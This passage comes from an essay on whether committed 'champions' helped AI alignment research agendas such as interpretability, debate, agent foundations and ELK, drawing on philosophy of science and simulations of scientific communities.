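Kitcher thought the people working on B could help their field even if they were unreasonable. By the 1790s, Joseph Priestley was one of the last defenders of phlogiston. He probably defended it for longer than the evidence justified, but Kitcher still thought it was good for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift. Du Toit was right, but a field that wants people like him also has to tolerate people like Priestley, who keep defending theories that turn out to be wrong.

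A field without champions can settle on an answer too early. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers. Early evidence convinced most researchers that bacteria were not the cause, and work on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped, though that explanation later proved right for many ulcers.

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports a related problem in 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. The simulated scientists ran experiments, built theories and copied parts of each other's. When they strongly preferred to copy the theories that seemed to fit the collected data best, they explored fewer possibilities. They discarded bad theories efficiently but failed to find better ones, and they overestimated how good their own were, especially on more complex problems.

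Somebody who ignores apparent success would help a community like this. But a champion can be the person everyone copies. In 2024, sparse autoencoders had improving scores and the support of a prestigious team, and Daniel Tan was one of the newcomers who followed the trend. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence for the value of champions whose work is unpopular than for the value of those whose work has become popular.

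According to *Scientific Polarization* (2017), simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggest that a community can benefit from people with strong initial opinions, because they keep exploring a theory when it looks unpromising. They become a problem if they are too stubborn to ever change their minds.

*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, separates the effects of stubborn belief from those of persistent work. In each round of its simulations, scientists choose a hypothesis to test, then share their data and how confident they are. If everyone tests the hypothesis they think most likely, the group does better when its members hold on to their own opinions than when they move towards their colleagues'. But if scientists are willing to explore hypotheses they don't favour, moving towards each other's opinions doesn't harm the group. On this evidence, a field needs some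 people to commit to working on a long shot, but nobody has to overestimate its chances, so Christiano's 10% is enough, provided it isn't an overestimate.

Another possibility is that each researcher keeps several theories in mind. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated this with the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Eight agents measured how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight measured how its mass changed. When the agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups correctly came to favour oxygen.

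Researchers like this could keep an unpopular idea alive without championing it. But the simulated agents start out knowing both theories, whereas Matolcsi worked at ARC for fifteen months without fully understanding its plan. Learning several such agendas well would take most of a career, so alignment will probably keep depending on specialists.

### Would others have begun the work?

A champion makes less difference if somebody else would have started the same work at about the same time, as somebody probably would have in interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) dates the technique of visualising what individual neurons respond to from 2015, when Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, including Chris Olah, introduced it. That work was not independent of Olah, but other researchers were making saliency maps, which highlight the parts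 of an input that most affect a network's decision. It is less clear that anyone else would have tried to read whole algorithms from the weights, the part of Olah's programme that colleagues doubted most.

In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 recalls debate as one of three proposals from around 2018 for supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge alone, and thinks the three may have been equivalent. The other two were Christiano's iterated amplification, which combines many AIs that imitate people into a more capable system, and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next AI. Alignment researchers discussed amplification far more than debate. Work on the general problem would therefore have gone ahead without Irving, though perhaps without the theorems about honest and dishonest debaters. Christiano also co-wrote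 the debate paper, so the proposals were not independent discoveries.

Parts of agent foundations had academic precedents. The philosopher Haim Gaifman wrote in 2004 about assigning probabilities to unproved statements of arithmetic, and in 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described agents that are part of their environment. Neither line of work grew into a programme for making AI safe. If MIRI had not existed, academics might have solved some of the same puzzles, but they would have had little reason to connect them with each other or with AI risk.

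ELK is the hardest of the four agendas to imagine without its champion, Christiano. The experiments by Collin Burns, EleutherAI and Redwood came after ARC's report. But Christiano regards full reverse engineering as quite similar to ARC's current agenda, so other people were already looking for explanations of what networks do, though not in the form he wanted.

All this is guesswork about what people would have done without the champions. They probably brought interpretability and debate forward by a few years, and they may have been essential to the other two.

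### Did people outside use the results?

Interpretability is the agenda that outsiders have used the most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had contributors from more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIT and Harvard. Scientists in other fields have found uses for it too. Amodei wrote in 2025 that recent papers had shown interpretability could help explain the patterns that AI finds in DNA and protein data. His company, Anthropic, pays for a lot of interpretability research, so he is not a neutral judge. But biologists have no obvious reason to care whether Olah was right about AI safety.

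Debate has attracted complexity theorists, experimenters who study human judges, and a Google DeepMind team that used a simple version of it in training. The experimenters have used the original idea rather than the repaired rules.

ARC has had fewer followers, though some are well qualified. Shallow Review lists a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. Aaronson is the complexity theorist who had praised logical induction. The contest on random networks also produced methods that ARC can use, but nobody has yet used ARC's explanations to make a trained model safer.

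Agent foundations does worst on this test. Mathematicians and philosophers have admired some of its results, but no AI developer is known to have relied on them. The essay on OpenAI, however, is enthusiastic about using a theory of intelligence to align neural networks that developers built without one. It argues that MIRI and Christiano both seem to have overlooked this possibility because they assumed such a theory would mainly help people build a different kind of AI from scratch.

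### Did they change course when evidence came?

Champions in all four agendas made some changes in response to evidence. MIRI gave up two research programmes, Nanda's team lowered its aims, Irving and his colleagues changed the rules of debate, and ARC reformulated ELK.

The champions changed their methods much faster than their opinion of the underlying problem. Nanda's team changed course fastest, within months of choosing a practical test. In debate, the first repair came about three years after the flaw was published. MIRI took over a decade to part with its agent foundations team, partly because no experiment could have settled the matter sooner. Speed therefore reflects the kind of evidence an agenda produces as much as the character of the people working on it.

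Changing course quickly isn't always good for the field either. If Nick Cammarata is right that individual neurons are easy to understand after all, Google DeepMind and Anthropic lowered their aims too soon. Redwood Research, unlike MIRI, had a reputation for changing course quickly. Critics complained that at least two of its changes had been unnecessarily disruptive and that several people had lost their jobs as a result. Redwood later developed AI control, which other safety researchers have taken up, so the changes may have been worthwhile.

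Kitcher's example of the chemists shows why a field might want its members to respond differently to the same disappointing result. If they all respond in the same way, a single misleading experiment can leave an agenda with nobody working on it. Leo Gao and Nanda saw much of the same evidence about autoencoders and drew different conclusions. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches as a result.

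### Champions whose agendas faded

The four agendas are a biased sample because people still talk about them. Other agendas had champions who were just as committed but achieved less.

One was the search for impact measures, which would penalise an AI for changing the world too much, so that even an AI with the wrong goal would do little damage. A robot fetching coffee, for example, would have a reason not to knock over a vase on the way. It is hard to define "too much" without leaving loopholes or forbidding useful work. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, concluded that no existing approach met his standards, and later withdrew his support for the standards themselves. While working on the problem, he had said that he had no good explanation of how a solution would scale to very capable AI, but he kept getting surprising experimental results. He eventually stopped working on impact measures,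 as did at least one other researcher.

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) says that in early 2022 he and Quintin Pope noticed "glaring problems" in the classical arguments about alignment and developed shard theory in response. The theory holds that training gives an agent many goals, each active in particular situations, instead of one goal it always maximises. Most of the posts LessWrong lists under *shard theory* date from 2022 and 2023. Turner wrote that he got stuck and burned out before he could get past the basics. A later assessment, *what should we think about shard theory*, calls the theory a useful lens but its conclusions about alignment largely wrong. But Turner has said that without the theory he would not have tried one of his later experimental projects.

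Neither agenda had an organisation built around it, whereas agent foundations and ELK did. But a committed champion with an organisation was not always enough. In 2023 Connor Leahy's company, Conjecture, proposed cognitive emulation, which means building AI that reaches its answers only by steps people can follow. Conjecture published few technical results, and the idea attracted little work elsewhere.

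Other approaches grew without one dominant champion. Many companies, nonprofits and governments now test models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes did a lot to build this area, but few of her colleagues doubted that somebody should run these tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, had several prominent backers at once. Christiano, Irving, Leike and Dario Amodei all worked on it. The method helped make language models useful to the public.

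These approaches had immediate users, so they didn't need anyone to defend them for years. The comparison suggests that champions matter most for work that nobody can use yet, which is also where it is hardest to check whether their conviction is justified. Having a champion did not guarantee that an agenda would survive.

The comparison can't include the agendas that nobody championed. If a good idea appeared in one blog post in 2015 and its author then took another job, it won't show up in surveys or staff lists. Counting such ideas could show that champions were far more valuable than the record suggests, or the ideas might mostly have deserved to disappear. None of the agendas has yet been tested on the kind of AI it was meant for, so researchers can count papers and people but can't measure how well the agendas prevent disasters.

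### Are ambitious bets in short supply?

Christiano would like some people to start thinking now about alternatives to existing alignment methods. If those methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, he expects people to have months or years, not decades, to find another approach. He thinks they will spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats, and that AI systems may still be producing superficially impressive "slop" when asked for strategy or new concepts. In 2016 he described what advanced AI might look like if nobody made a fundamental discovery about intelligence, and he considers this a good description of 2026. To him, this suggests that researchers can prepare for future systems before they exist.

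He also argues that if every safety project with ARC's resources were as promising as ARC, most could fail and the few successes would still greatly reduce the risk. This works only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason, an assumption the example of thirty researchers also depended on.

One commenter thought Christiano was too generous to the rest of the field. The commenter believed that most of what people call alignment research adjusts the tasks and rewards used in training, and that no current technique has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. If so, the field needs new approaches even more than Christiano says, though ARC's may still not be the right one.

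Funders could pay for ambitious work without believing in it, but researchers have to put up with years of unimpressive results. In interpretability, according to Gao, a more rigorous explanation of a simple behaviour takes much more work than the old kind but looks no more impressive to most readers, so few people want to write that paper. Another commenter on his essay suggested calling an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if the work feels very limited today. Few people will do ten years of such work unless they believe in it or somebody protects them from the usual incentives.

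### Did too many people stay too long?

A May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers lists methods for understanding neural networks that caused excitement and then disappointed people. In 2020 researchers found that some saliency maps barely changed when they replaced parts of a network with random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021 others found a neuron in a language model that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on one behaviour of a large model and found only a partial explanation, which worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the task.

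The essay also argues that the goal is unrealistic, because the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes and nobody can compress them into a paragraph without losing the rare cases where danger is most likely. It concludes that support for the field should depend on its record and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Others had raised similar doubts. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the writer describes being asked after a talk what the point of the work was, and complains that most of it was not even aimed at being useful.

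The criticism is strongest on money and attention, since newcomers could easily have taken Anthropic's enthusiasm for evidence. But parts of the essay's list are unfair. Saliency maps were never meant to recover a network's algorithm, so their failure is weak evidence against Olah's programme. The essay also recommends representation engineering, a method its writers use themselves, which studies and changes patterns spread across many neurons. Their advice has held up fairly well, since the method that rescued Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much closer to representation engineering than to tracing circuits. Still, that method found something useful by looking inside a model, only months after the essay put the returns at "roughly nonexistent".

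The field also lost less time than the essay implies, at least on autoencoders. About a year and a half passed between Anthropic's first big result and the DeepMind team's announcement that it would work less on autoencoders. The bigger mistake may have been putting so many people on one method. Gao mentions several other routes to full understanding, including breaking up a network's weights instead of its activity, and singular learning theory, which might explain mathematically how models generalise. The field could have kept Olah's goal and spread its researchers more evenly among the methods for reaching it.

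*What just happened?* describes a different sort of harm. As Christiano's predictions about AI came true, people took this as evidence for OpenAI's research and strategy too, because he worked there and did not criticise the company publicly. The writer argues that work done in the name of alignment, including learning from human feedback, then helped OpenAI produce ChatGPT and accelerated the whole industry. Christiano disputes part of this and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without training on human feedback. Whoever is right, a champion's reputation can lend credibility to an employer as well as an agenda. Kitcher's model also does not account for research that makes the original problem worse.

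How much talent an agenda might waste depends mostly on how many people work on it. By Stephen McAleese's count, ARC and the surviving agent foundations groups make up only 2% of technical safety researchers. The field therefore loses little by keeping both agendas, even if they turn out to be worthless, though these researchers are probably more able than average and could have done well elsewhere. The greater danger may be that such small groups never reach a critical mass. Nanda was probably right that another recruit would have added more elsewhere than in interpretability, which had about ten times as many people.

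On this evidence, champions probably helped the field explore better by keeping small agendas going, but made it explore worse when one champion's favourite method became the obvious choice for newcomers. Despite his enthusiasm, Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go towards a scientific understanding of AI systems, with "a bit of effort" for the most promising fundamentally new methods.
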